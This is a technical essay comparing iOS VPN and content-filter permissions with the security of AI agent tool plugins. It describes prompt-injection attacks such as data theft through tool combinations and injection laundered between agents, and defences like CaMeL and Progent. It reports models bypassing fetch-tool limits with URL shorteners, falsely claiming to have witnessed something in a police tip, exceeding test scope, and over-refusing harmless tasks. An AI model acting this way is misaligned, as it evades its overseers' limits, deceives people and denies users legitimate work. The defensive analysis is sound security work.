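Sandboxes and split tools limit what each plugin can do alone. They do much less to limit what plugins can do in combination, because the model can carry a stranger's instructions from one benign plugin to another. Apple's controls do not need to address this problem, because iOS providers handle packets only as data.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

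- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attack that plants instructions in text to steal data through an agent fails if the agent has no access to data worth stealing, never sees the instructions, or cannot send the data anywhere.

The third ability is the easiest to overlook. Willison says a tool has it if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click, because stolen data can travel inside the address. The `web-fetch` tool in the documentation example therefore has two of the abilities, since it brings in pages that strangers wrote and sends out whatever the model puts in the address. Adding `read-file` gives the agent all three.

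A single tool server can also supply the whole set. In 2025, researchers found this problem in GitHub's official server, which could read public issues, read the user's private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could file an issue telling the agent to copy private information into a pull request that the attacker could read. The narrow grant for labelling issues would prevent this leak, because a token for one public repository cannot read private ones.

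Willison lists more than a dozen similar flaws in commercial products. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do the same when a user combines one developer's email tool with another's web tool, and MCP encourages such combinations.

### Counting combinations of tools

Suppose an agent has five tools that read private data, four that read untrusted text and three that send data out. The user has made 12 grants, but these create 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 routes that use one tool of each kind. A fourth sending tool adds 5 × 4 = 20 more. The user approving it sees one modest request, perhaps to post in a team's chat, but not the 20 new routes.

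| Change to the agent | Grants | Risky triples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 |
| Add one sending tool | 13 | 80 |
| Remove one tool of each kind | 9 | 24 |
| Remove all three sending tools | 9 | 0 |

The changes in the last two rows each remove three grants, but only one of those changes makes the agent safe from this attack. An attacker needs only one working triple, so trimming every group a little achieves much less than removing one ability completely. The count measures how much an auditor would have to check, not the chance of an attack. It is also calculated as if each tool had one ability, which is untrue of `web-fetch`.

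Combining tools can also defeat the checks inside a single server. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool refuses any command containing `rm`, which deletes files. But an attacker can use the file-writing tool to put `rm` in a script, then run the script with the command tool, which doesn't check the script's contents.

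Zha and colleagues built a program that searched 10,121 servers for security flaws. It produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of which involved a chain of tools. Most of these are unconfirmed leads. In a sample of 100 servers, the researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 chain reports, and the last tool did not cause the harm by itself in any of those 19. Someone reviewing the tools separately could easily have approved them all. The search did not cover chains that run between servers.

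### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

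Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. A person could approve its actions, or the agent could start a new session with an empty context, which leaves any malicious text behind.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Developers can stop the attack by giving up any one property:

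| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only messages from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model |
| A and C | It works in a test environment without real mail | There is nothing private to forward |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The inbox does not reach the attacker |

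Each restriction removes something people want from an email assistant. The first version would ignore a new customer, and the second could not manage a real inbox. The third relies on a list of recipients or a careful reviewer, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous prompts, and Meta warns that users may confirm a request without thinking.

An agent can sometimes change which pair of capabilities it has during a session. It might research a question on the open web without access to private data, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal files. An injection from the web could still distort its answer, but could not make the agent send the files out.

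*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. Willison later added the objection that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that sorts a public project's issues might have no private data to lose, but an injection could still make it close every issue. The rule is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

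Hosts would need to know each tool's properties to apply the rule automatically. Meta suggests that tool calls could declare those properties. MCP's four current annotations cover whether a tool makes changes or has outside contact, but not whether it reads private data.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The Rule of Two removes one of an agent's three abilities. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to let the agent keep all three by preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans without seeing untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no access to powerful tools.

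Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes in Google Drive and send a summary to a colleague. Based on the account by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
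2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the second, "quarantined" model, which returns a summary.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits these labels from the notes.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a security policy. In CaMeL this is a Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The policy could refuse to send the summary to someone with no right to read the notes.

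If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. The program has no step for emailing a stranger, and the quarantined model cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning the agent can only follow a plan based on trusted information.

An attacker still has some influence. The injection could make the summary false. If the program alerts the finance team when the notes mention an unpaid invoice, anyone who can edit the notes can trigger the alert. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, an attacker can choose where the message goes, and the policy in step 5 is supposed to catch cases like this.

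CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted. A malicious server's tool description, such as the one for the clock tool that got past AgentBox, would go straight to the planning model. CaMeL therefore protects against hostile content that arrives through legitimate tools, but the host still needs a way to vet the tools.

CaMeL's existing interpreter can also label a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted text. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email contains a request to do so. Without that request, the value can keep its trusted label even though it depended on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this fault.

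### Where the likeness to Apple's content filter ends

CaMeL resembles the iOS content filter, in which one part reads traffic but cannot send it, and the other uses the network but cannot read the traffic. Because the part that handles risky material may misbehave, both designs withhold the powers it would need to do serious harm.

However, Apple's split stops private data from reaching the filter's developer, while CaMeL's stops a stranger's instructions from reaching the planner.

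A data provider also differs from a quarantined model in that it returns only a verdict. The quarantined model returns text, which the agent often has to send somewhere to finish the task. Separating the two models therefore cannot prevent every leak, so CaMeL needs policies on which data may go where.

Apple could settle that question with one answer for all content filters because they all do the same job, but the right policy for an agent depends on the user's files, contacts and request. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any policies, partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. Their experiments therefore tested CaMeL's separation of planning from reading, but not how well people could write the policies.

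CaMeL does not confine plugins either, whereas Apple's sandbox applies to the filter developer's own code.

### When one agent instructs another

In some systems, an orchestrator agent passes tasks to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL can fail at this handover. They built an orchestrator with two specialists, one for querying a database and one for sending emails and Slack messages, and ran CaMeL separately on each of the three agents. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A malicious database entry contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

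The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans, but the orchestrator's request to the messaging agent included the summary containing the injection. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the injection and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

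Multi-CaMeL divides each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction. The interpreter does not allow the instruction to depend on anything a tool has returned, so the sending agent has to pass the summary as a variable.

They tested both designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a common prompt injection benchmark. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which they combined into 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

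| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the ordinary version of CaMeL used boundary laundering.

CaMeL also lowered the task success rate, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two models.

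Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result turns out to be incomplete, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps that its program already includes. In some cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the orchestrator's program continued as normal. CaMeL also requires developers to document the format of each tool's output, because the planning model has to write code to process that output before seeing it.

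*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with static verification, which checks a program without running it. But CaMeL remains difficult to fit into an existing agent. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which tests defences against injections that adapt to them, left CaMeL out of one benchmark because including it would have meant replacing the core of the defence.

### Progent: checking each call against a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. The checker follows a policy in which each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its inputs. By default, the checker blocks any call that matches no rule.

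In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever it says in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". CaMeL would struggle with this request, because its planning model would have to write the program without reading the email. Progent handles it in stages:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for three more tools, which read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages.
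3. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions falls within another, compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one did not, so it needs approval.
4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows `send_email`, so the checker blocks the call. If the injection also fools the model into proposing such a rule, the proposal needs approval like any other expansion.
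6. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

Progent applies a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow between approvals. OAuth tokens under MCP, by contrast, tend to gain scopes as a task goes on.

With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

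In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who never refuses. The solver's guarantee therefore did not lower the attack rates, which depended on how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. Most of the reduction came from the first policy. When Shi and colleagues used it without updates, the attack rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. That result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which should reduce reviewer fatigue, but the decisions can be hard. In the example, both the legitimate request for more tools and the malicious one come from the text of an email.

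Progent controls which calls an agent can make but does not track where the data in them came from. The rule in step 4 fixes the recipient of a Slack message but does not restrict the text. If a task required emailing strangers, the policy would have to allow that, and an injection might then determine what the emails said. CaMeL's labels could catch a resulting leak if someone had written a suitable policy.

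*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticizes Progent for not addressing attacks that affect only the agent's written answer, and for depending on correct and complete policies. An injection might also cause an update that loosens the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update process, including one that told the model to allow all tools, and found that they raised the success rate only slightly. The solver prevents an update from silently expanding the agent's permissions, but it cannot help if the user approves a bad expansion.

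Which tools Progent can check depends on how it is installed. Users can run it as a proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy cannot check built-in tools that do not use MCP. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### Will better-trained models be enough?

Both defences add complexity, and CaMeL also makes agents less useful. If training could make models ignore injected instructions, neither would be needed.

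The newest results give this view some support. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent benchmark without CaMeL, so CaMeL had none left to stop. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, the model in Progent's main experiments. The tests differ, so these figures do not measure a trend, but a defence that looked essential for an older model may add little for a newer one.

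Low attack success rates can have other causes. Only 2.1% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded, but the model completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

A more serious problem is that many benchmarks use fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adjust their methods in response to the results succeeded more than 90% of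 the time against most of the defences. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

Those defences are more than a year old, so the figures do not apply directly to current models. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. They warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general immunity.

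Even a very low success rate can be too high when attacks take little effort to repeat. If each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000). An attacker could also send the same message to a million agents and expect it to work on about 900. Willison points out that stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

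How much confinement an agent needs depends on what it can reach. A well-trained model may be enough for an agent that summarises public web pages. If an agent can read a company's contracts and email anyone, a single successful attack could do lasting damage, so a limit outside the model is easier to justify even if the agent completes fewer tasks.

### Getting round a restriction without an attacker

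Resistance to injection does not help when the agent looks for a way past a rule on its own. Errico and colleagues warned in 2025 that a helpful agent may keep trying other ways to perform a blocked operation so that it can finish its task. This can happen even when every call is valid and the software has no bugs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases of this kind. Claude models had:

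- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used URL shorteners to get around limits in Claude's own fetch tool

Some of the cases involved US government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact on the outside world.

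A URL shortener gives a web page a second address that redirects to the original. A tool permission that blocks certain addresses may let the short one through, and the tool then follows the redirect to the blocked page. An allow-list is safer, provided it leaves out shorteners and the tool checks each redirect as well as the address it first requests.

A more serious incident happened during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The task was a hacking exercise, and the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the incident shows that a capable model can exceed its task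 when nothing outside the model enforces the limits.

Those limits can work when they are set up correctly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports on recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. Where it had used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find models exploiting gaps that staff had left by misconfiguring sandboxes. Anthropic now also runs a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

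Developers who use packet tunnels as content filters are working around Apple's rules too, but their apps still have to go through App Review. An agent can try a workaround in the middle of a task without any review.

Designers therefore have to decide what happens after a refusal. Progent returns an error so the agent can adjust and continue, which helps with unintended mistakes but also lets the agent look for a way around the refusal. AgentBox stops the run, which is safer but abandons more legitimate work. An auditor can test how a system handles refusals by blocking a tool the task needs and watching what the agent does next.

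## Tracking data that leaves the device and traffic that escapes the rule

A permission system can only control data that passes through it. iOS cannot track a user's traffic once it reaches a VPN company's server, just as an agent host cannot track the data in a tool call once it reaches a remote operator. Data may also leave the device by a route that the rules do not cover. VPN apps have long had both problems.

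### What Facebook did with Onavo

Facebook, now called Meta, bought the analytics company Onavo in October 2013. Onavo's free VPN app, Onavo Protect, sent a phone's traffic through the company's servers. In the app's App Store listing, Onavo promised to keep users and their data safe. It disclosed there that it analysed information about app use, but not that Facebook would use the results for its own business.

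The app collected far more than a VPN needs. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (Abraham, 2023), it recorded which apps were on a person's phone, how often and how long they used each one, what they did in it, and the exact addresses of web pages they visited. The judgment's list covers iPhones and Android phones together, so it doesn't show how much came from iOS. Facebook's internal documents called the app "a business intelligence tool" that revealed, for a sample of users, "nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device". Facebook anonymised and aggregated the data and used it to guide its advertising, products and commercial strategy.

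In 2018 a UK parliamentary committee published internal Facebook emails. CircleID (2018) reported that the committee's chairman, Damian Collins, said Onavo's data had helped Facebook decide which firms to buy. Onavo could analyse the traffic without exploiting a flaw in iOS, because iOS sent it to the server the user had approved.

In August 2018, Apple suggested that Facebook withdraw Onavo Protect, having recently banned apps from collecting information about a user's other apps for analytics or advertising, according to Fortune (2018). Facebook agreed but maintained that it had always been clear about its use of data. Copies already installed continued to work, AppleInsider reported, and the service ran until May 2019.

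In July 2023, the Australian court ordered two Facebook subsidiaries to pay A$10 million each for misleading store listings between February 2016 and October 2017, not for collecting the data. The companies had disclosed the other uses of the data, but only outside the listings. The 12-page terms of service did not mention that Facebook would receive the data, and users had to follow another link to a 10-page privacy policy to find out. The parties agreed that the listings were not deliberately misleading, and the court dismissed the claim against Meta. Australians had installed the app 271,220 times, so the penalties came to about A$74 per installation.

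### What guideline 5.4 forbids

In June 2019, the month after Onavo shut down, Apple introduced a much stricter rule, according to Top10VPN's *Free VPN iOS Apps Data Sharing Investigation*. Guideline 5.4 forbids developers of VPN apps to "sell, use, or disclose to third parties any data for any purpose" and requires their privacy policies to include this commitment. Before a user buys or uses the service, the app must also show a screen explaining what data it will collect and how it will use it. The penalties are removal from the App Store, a block on other distribution and possible expulsion from Apple's developer programme.

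The rule is strict but unclear. A VPN company has to use some data, such as each packet's destination, to provide the service, so the ban on "use" cannot be literal. Apple also doesn't specify in this guideline whether a parent company, as Facebook was to Onavo, counts as a third party. Elsewhere in its guidelines, Apple groups parent companies and subsidiaries with the third parties that may receive an app's data, which suggests that a parent company does count.

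Developers have had trouble getting Apple to explain the rule. In another forum thread, *Guideline 5.4*, one asked whether it bans advertising code that runs in the app but never touches the tunnel. Apple recommended a consultation with App Review, but a developer reported that App Review had turned down their request for one. AnchorFree, whose VPN apps shared users' approximate location with advertisers, told Top10VPN in 2019 that Apple did not mean the ban literally.

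However it interprets the rule, Apple relies on the company's promise to follow it. App Review can read the privacy policy and try the app, but neither shows what happens to the traffic on the company's servers.

### How well VPN apps keep the rule

Outside researchers also cannot check what a company's servers do with tunnelled traffic. They can check whether the company makes the promise and what its app sends to other companies.

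Many companies have failed even to make the promise properly. In June 2019, Top10VPN found that 16 of the 20 most popular free VPN apps on iOS had privacy policies that appeared to break the new rule. More recently, TechRadar's *Thousands of iOS and Android VPNs are hiding behind fake websites* audited 1,387 iOS VPN apps and found 13 that shared an unedited template telling users to write to `support@example.com`. The template made no commitments about VPN traffic, so these apps had reached the store without the promise Apple requires. Another 78 apps had policies of 250 words or fewer. All of TechRadar's main validity checks were passed by 61.4% of the apps, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the audit examined websites and documents, not how companies handled data.

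Evidence about the apps' behaviour is weaker for iOS. Gizmodo reports a 2026 study by Proton in which 85% of 390 VPN apps contained trackers, which are pieces of code that collect data for analytics or advertising. Proton sells a competing VPN, and its tracker data came from scans of Android apps. *MVPNalyzer* (Wang, 2026) found at least one security or privacy deficiency in 247 of 281 free VPN apps, but these were also Android apps. For iOS, BetaNews' *One in four free mobile VPN apps fail privacy checks* reports that 25% of the VPN apps examined by Zimperium, a mobile security company, lacked a valid privacy manifest. This is the file in which a developer declares an app's use of data, and lacking a valid one breaks a different Apple rule.

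It can also be hard to find out who made the promise. The Tech Transparency Project found that Chinese companies secretly owned one in five of the 100 most popular free VPNs in the US App Store in 2024. Chinese law can require them to hand over users' data. TechRadar's *These free VPNs may have ties to China's military* reports that thirteen of the apps were still in the store in May 2025. Hidden ownership doesn't prove that a company has misused data, but it makes the company harder to hold to its promise.

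These studies are strong evidence that Apple enforces its paperwork requirements poorly, but they do not show how many iOS VPN companies sell or misuse their customers' traffic.

### What encryption hides from the tunnel

VPN users get much of their protection from HTTPS, the encryption that most websites and apps already use. When an app opens an HTTPS connection, it and the site's server agree on keys that nobody else has. The VPN adds a second layer of encryption and removes only that layer at its own server, so the VPN company can see the phone's connections but cannot read the pages or messages they carry. This protection comes from the developers of the app and the site, not from Apple's entitlement or the VPN.

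Encryption limited what Facebook could learn from Snapchat's traffic. *Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), a court filing by advertisers suing the company, quotes a June 2016 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "because their traffic is encrypted we have no analytics about them". The advertisers allege that Facebook then used Onavo's technology to decrypt some traffic from Snapchat, and later from YouTube and Amazon.

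The alleged method relied on the user installing an additional root certificate. A phone accepts a site's certificate if it comes from an authority whose root certificate the phone trusts, so whoever controls the added root certificate can issue certificates in any site's name. Facebook's server could therefore pose as Snapchat's, decrypt the data from the phone, and pass it on to the real server over a separate encrypted connection.

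*How did Facebook intercept their competitor's encrypted mobile app traffic?* (2024) provides some independent support for this account. It examined old Android versions of Onavo Protect and found code that asked the user to install a certificate from "Facebook Research". (A separate app with that name later led Apple to revoke Facebook's certificates.) It also found that Snapchat did not use certificate pinning for its analytics traffic. Pinning makes an app accept only certificates chosen by its developer, so an extra root certificate does not help an eavesdropper. The analysis did not cover the iPhone app, and it is unclear how many users' traffic Facebook decrypted.

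An auditor should therefore check which root certificates a phone trusts as well as which VPN it uses. On an iPhone, root certificates added by the user appear under Certificate Trust Settings.

### What a remote tool server can read

HTTPS keeps others from reading a tool call in transit, but the operator of a remote tool server receives the inputs in readable form because the server is the call's destination. A VPN company only relays HTTPS traffic and cannot read the encrypted contents.

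| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Keep unnecessary data from reaching the operator | What happens to the data the tool needs |
| Contract | Make misuse costly and give the customer a right to inspect | Whether anyone will discover the misuse |
| Attestation | Show which program the server is running | Whether that program is safe |
| Logging by the host | Record what the agent sent, and when | What the operator did with it |

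**Data minimisation** is the only one of these that works even if the operator is dishonest. Apple's guidelines tell developers to use a picker where possible, so that a user can share one photo without giving the app the whole library. Similarly, when a user wants a hotel near their next meeting, an agent host can send the booking tool only the district and dates it needs, and withhold the calendar entry with the client's name and the agenda.

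The host should enforce this with ordinary code, since a prompt injection could cause the model to send more. It could reject any input field that is not on its own list, and check that a city field contains the name of a real city. A free-text field called "notes" or "context" would make these checks much less effective, because the model could put anything in it.

Contracts can require an operator to delete data after each call, name any subcontractors and allow inspections. Apple's guidelines similarly require an app's privacy policy to confirm that anyone receiving user data will protect it equally well. But a customer has to learn of a breach before enforcing the contract. The Onavo case took years even for a national regulator that could legally demand information.

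**Attestation** can reveal when an operator has changed a server's code without telling anyone. Special hardware in the server measures the software and signs the measurement. Before sending any data, the host checks that measurement against the one for a reviewed version. This goes further than Metere's signed clearances, which do not cover the running program. Attestation still depends on competent code review, and it does not cover any other company that receives the data from the approved program.

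Logging helps most after something has gone wrong. If an operator turns out to be dishonest, the host can check its log to see which customers' details the operator received. But a log containing those details is another copy of private data, so for routine calls the host might record only the tool, the time and the field names.

### Testing where the data goes

An auditor can start by comparing what software sends with what its developer has disclosed. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) did this for 324 Apple Vision Pro apps, running them automatically and recording their network requests. Of the 247 apps that sent any traffic, 188 (76%) had at least one privacy violation, and 61.1% of the privacy-related data flows lacked proper disclosure. The same approach would work for a VPN app or an agent host, but it shows only the first place the data goes.

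The auditor can plant markers to learn whether data is used later. For a VPN, the marker could be a secret web address on the auditor's own server, which the auditor visits without HTTPS so that the VPN company can read the full address. For a tool server, it could be an invented email address in a test document. If a stranger later visits the web address or writes to the email address, someone has probably used the data or passed it on.

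If no marker is triggered, the result is much harder to interpret. Suppose an operator passes on a random 1% of its records, and each leaked marker leads to a visit or message that the auditor can see. With 100 markers, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%; with 300, it is about 95%. An operator that only compiled statistics, as Facebook did with Onavo's data, might never trigger a marker.

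### Traffic that iOS leaves outside the tunnel

Even an honest VPN company can protect only the traffic that reaches it. A developer can turn on `includeAllNetworks`, which tells iOS to send all traffic through the tunnel and ignore any exclusions the developer has listed. Some traffic can still bypass the tunnel. Dos Santos describes exemptions for local services such as AirDrop, calls and messaging, Apple's push notifications, and communication between devices. Most are on by default so that these services keep working, but the developer can change them. An auditor should check each exemption as well as the main option.

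Researchers have also found traffic outside the tunnel that these exemptions do not explain. In March 2020, Proton reported that iOS 13.3.1 let some traffic bypass VPNs, and that three later updates had not fixed it. The researcher Horowitz found the same kind of problem in iOS 15.6 by recording his device's traffic at the router. Connections opened before the VPN started stayed open and could keep sending data outside the tunnel, according to MacRumors' *VPNs for iOS Are Broken and Apple Knows It, Says Security Researcher* (2022). Such leaks can reveal the user's real IP address and let the internet provider read anything the app has not encrypted.

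The VPN company Mullvad now offers a "Force all apps" setting, which appears to use `includeAllNetworks`. But PrivacySavvy's *iOS VPN Flaw Exposes Users Real IP Addresses During App Updates* reports that traffic still leaks while the VPN app updates itself. Disconnecting the VPN or turning the setting off before updating does not prevent the leak. Mullvad also expects the setting to break networking for a minority of users. PrivacySavvy says that Apple has not fixed the older leaks either.

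Content filters have had similar gaps on the Mac. *A whitelist is arbitrarily hiding Apple traffic from NEFilterDataProvider, creating data leaks* (2020), by the developer TripMode, reported that Apple had exempted some of its own apps from other companies' filters. TripMode should have blocked a FaceTime call, but the call went through and did not appear in TripMode's list of traffic. Apple removed these exemptions in macOS 11.2, but the case shows that a filter's own records can be incomplete.

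The best test is therefore to record traffic outside the phone. The auditor connects the phone to a Wi-Fi router that logs every connection, starts a long download and then turns on the VPN. After that, all the phone's internet traffic should go to the VPN server, apart from the documented exemptions. The auditor should repeat the test after updating the VPN app, restarting the phone and changing networks. The results apply only to that version of iOS and that app.

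### Agent actions outside the tool policy

An agent policy has the same kind of gap if it covers only tool servers. A company might remove `delete_file` from the tools that GitHub's server offers an agent, and log every MCP call. But if the agent can also run shell commands, it can still delete files with `git`, using credentials stored on the computer. GitHub would accept the change, and the MCP log would not record it.

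| Route | Why a policy on MCP calls misses it | Where to set a limit |
|---|---|---|
| The host's built-in file and web tools | The host runs them without a tool server | The host's own permission rules |
| Shell commands | One command can start almost any program | The operating system and the network |
| A local tool server's own connections | The host sees the call but not what the server does next | A sandbox around the server |
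| A script that runs later | It may start after the agent's session has ended | The account and computer that run it |

Blocking individual commands does little to restrict an agent's network access. If a rule forbids `curl`, a common program for fetching web addresses, the agent can write a few lines of Python that do the same thing. If the rules change during a task, a background program that the agent started earlier may keep its old access, much as a connection that an iPhone opened before the VPN started may stay outside the VPN. An administrator who tightens a policy should restart the agent and everything it has launched.

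A stronger approach is to run the agent, its shell and its local tool servers in one sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks and records each connection. This does roughly what `includeAllNetworks` is meant to do on iOS. It also needs exemptions, at least for the company that runs the model, and private data could leave through any permitted site. If the proxy allows GitHub, the agent could upload a confidential file to a stranger's project there.

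HTTPS makes this harder to detect, because the proxy can see that the agent contacted GitHub but not which project it used. A company can solve this by installing its own root certificate in the sandbox and decrypting the agent's traffic at the proxy. The advertisers accuse Facebook of using the same technique, but here the company is inspecting its own machines. The proxy would also handle passwords and private documents in readable form, so a break-in there could be worse than the leaks the decryption was meant to prevent.

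To test the boundary, an auditor can set up a web server that the policy forbids the agent to contact. The auditor tries to reach it through the built-in web tool, a shell command, a short script and a local tool server, then compares the network's log with the host's to find connections the host failed to record. If any connection reaches the server, the policy was not fully enforced. The auditor should run the commands directly as well as asking the agent to run them, because the model may refuse, which would not show that the boundary works.

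## Revoking a grant and limiting what remains

An audit may show that an app or tool server misuses its access, or the user may no longer need it. Someone then has to stop the software from acting again and find out what it has already taken or changed. On iOS, the owner, an administrator and Apple can each end a grant, and the effect on installed copies depends on who does it.

### Who can end a grant on iOS

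| Who acts | What they do | What happens to installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| User | Deletes the VPN configuration | The app stays, but it has no tunnel until the user allows a new configuration |
| User | Deletes the app | The app goes, but a root certificate from a separate profile stays |
| Administrator | Removes a managed app | The app and its data on the phone go |
| Administrator | Revokes the app's licence only | The app works for up to 30 more days, then stops opening; its data stays |
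| User or administrator | Removes the enrolment profile | The settings and managed apps that came with it normally go too |
| Apple | Removes the app from the App Store | They keep working, as Onavo's did |
| Apple | Ends the developer's membership | In-house apps stop; the effect on App Store copies is unclear |
| Apple | Revokes a certificate | In-house apps stop; App Store apps keep working while the developer remains a member |

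Quinn explains in *Using NEVPNManager to detect VPN status and consistently returning NEVPNStatusInvalid* that an app cannot modify another app's VPN configuration. A security app could therefore warn about a bad VPN, but the device's owner would have to remove it.

Administrators can remotely remove a managed app or revoke its licence, but revoking only the licence of a spying app could leave it running for a month. Removing a managed VPN's profile seems to work faster. A developer reports in *How to know when `NEPacketTunnelProvider` has been cleaned up?* that the running tunnel disconnects when the profile is removed. On supervised devices, an organisation can also stop users from removing the enrolment profile, according to Apple's *Device management security overview*.

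Under its developer agreement, Apple can end a membership immediately for dishonesty, such as hiding an app's features from reviewers. For many other breaches, the developer first gets 30 days to fix the problem.

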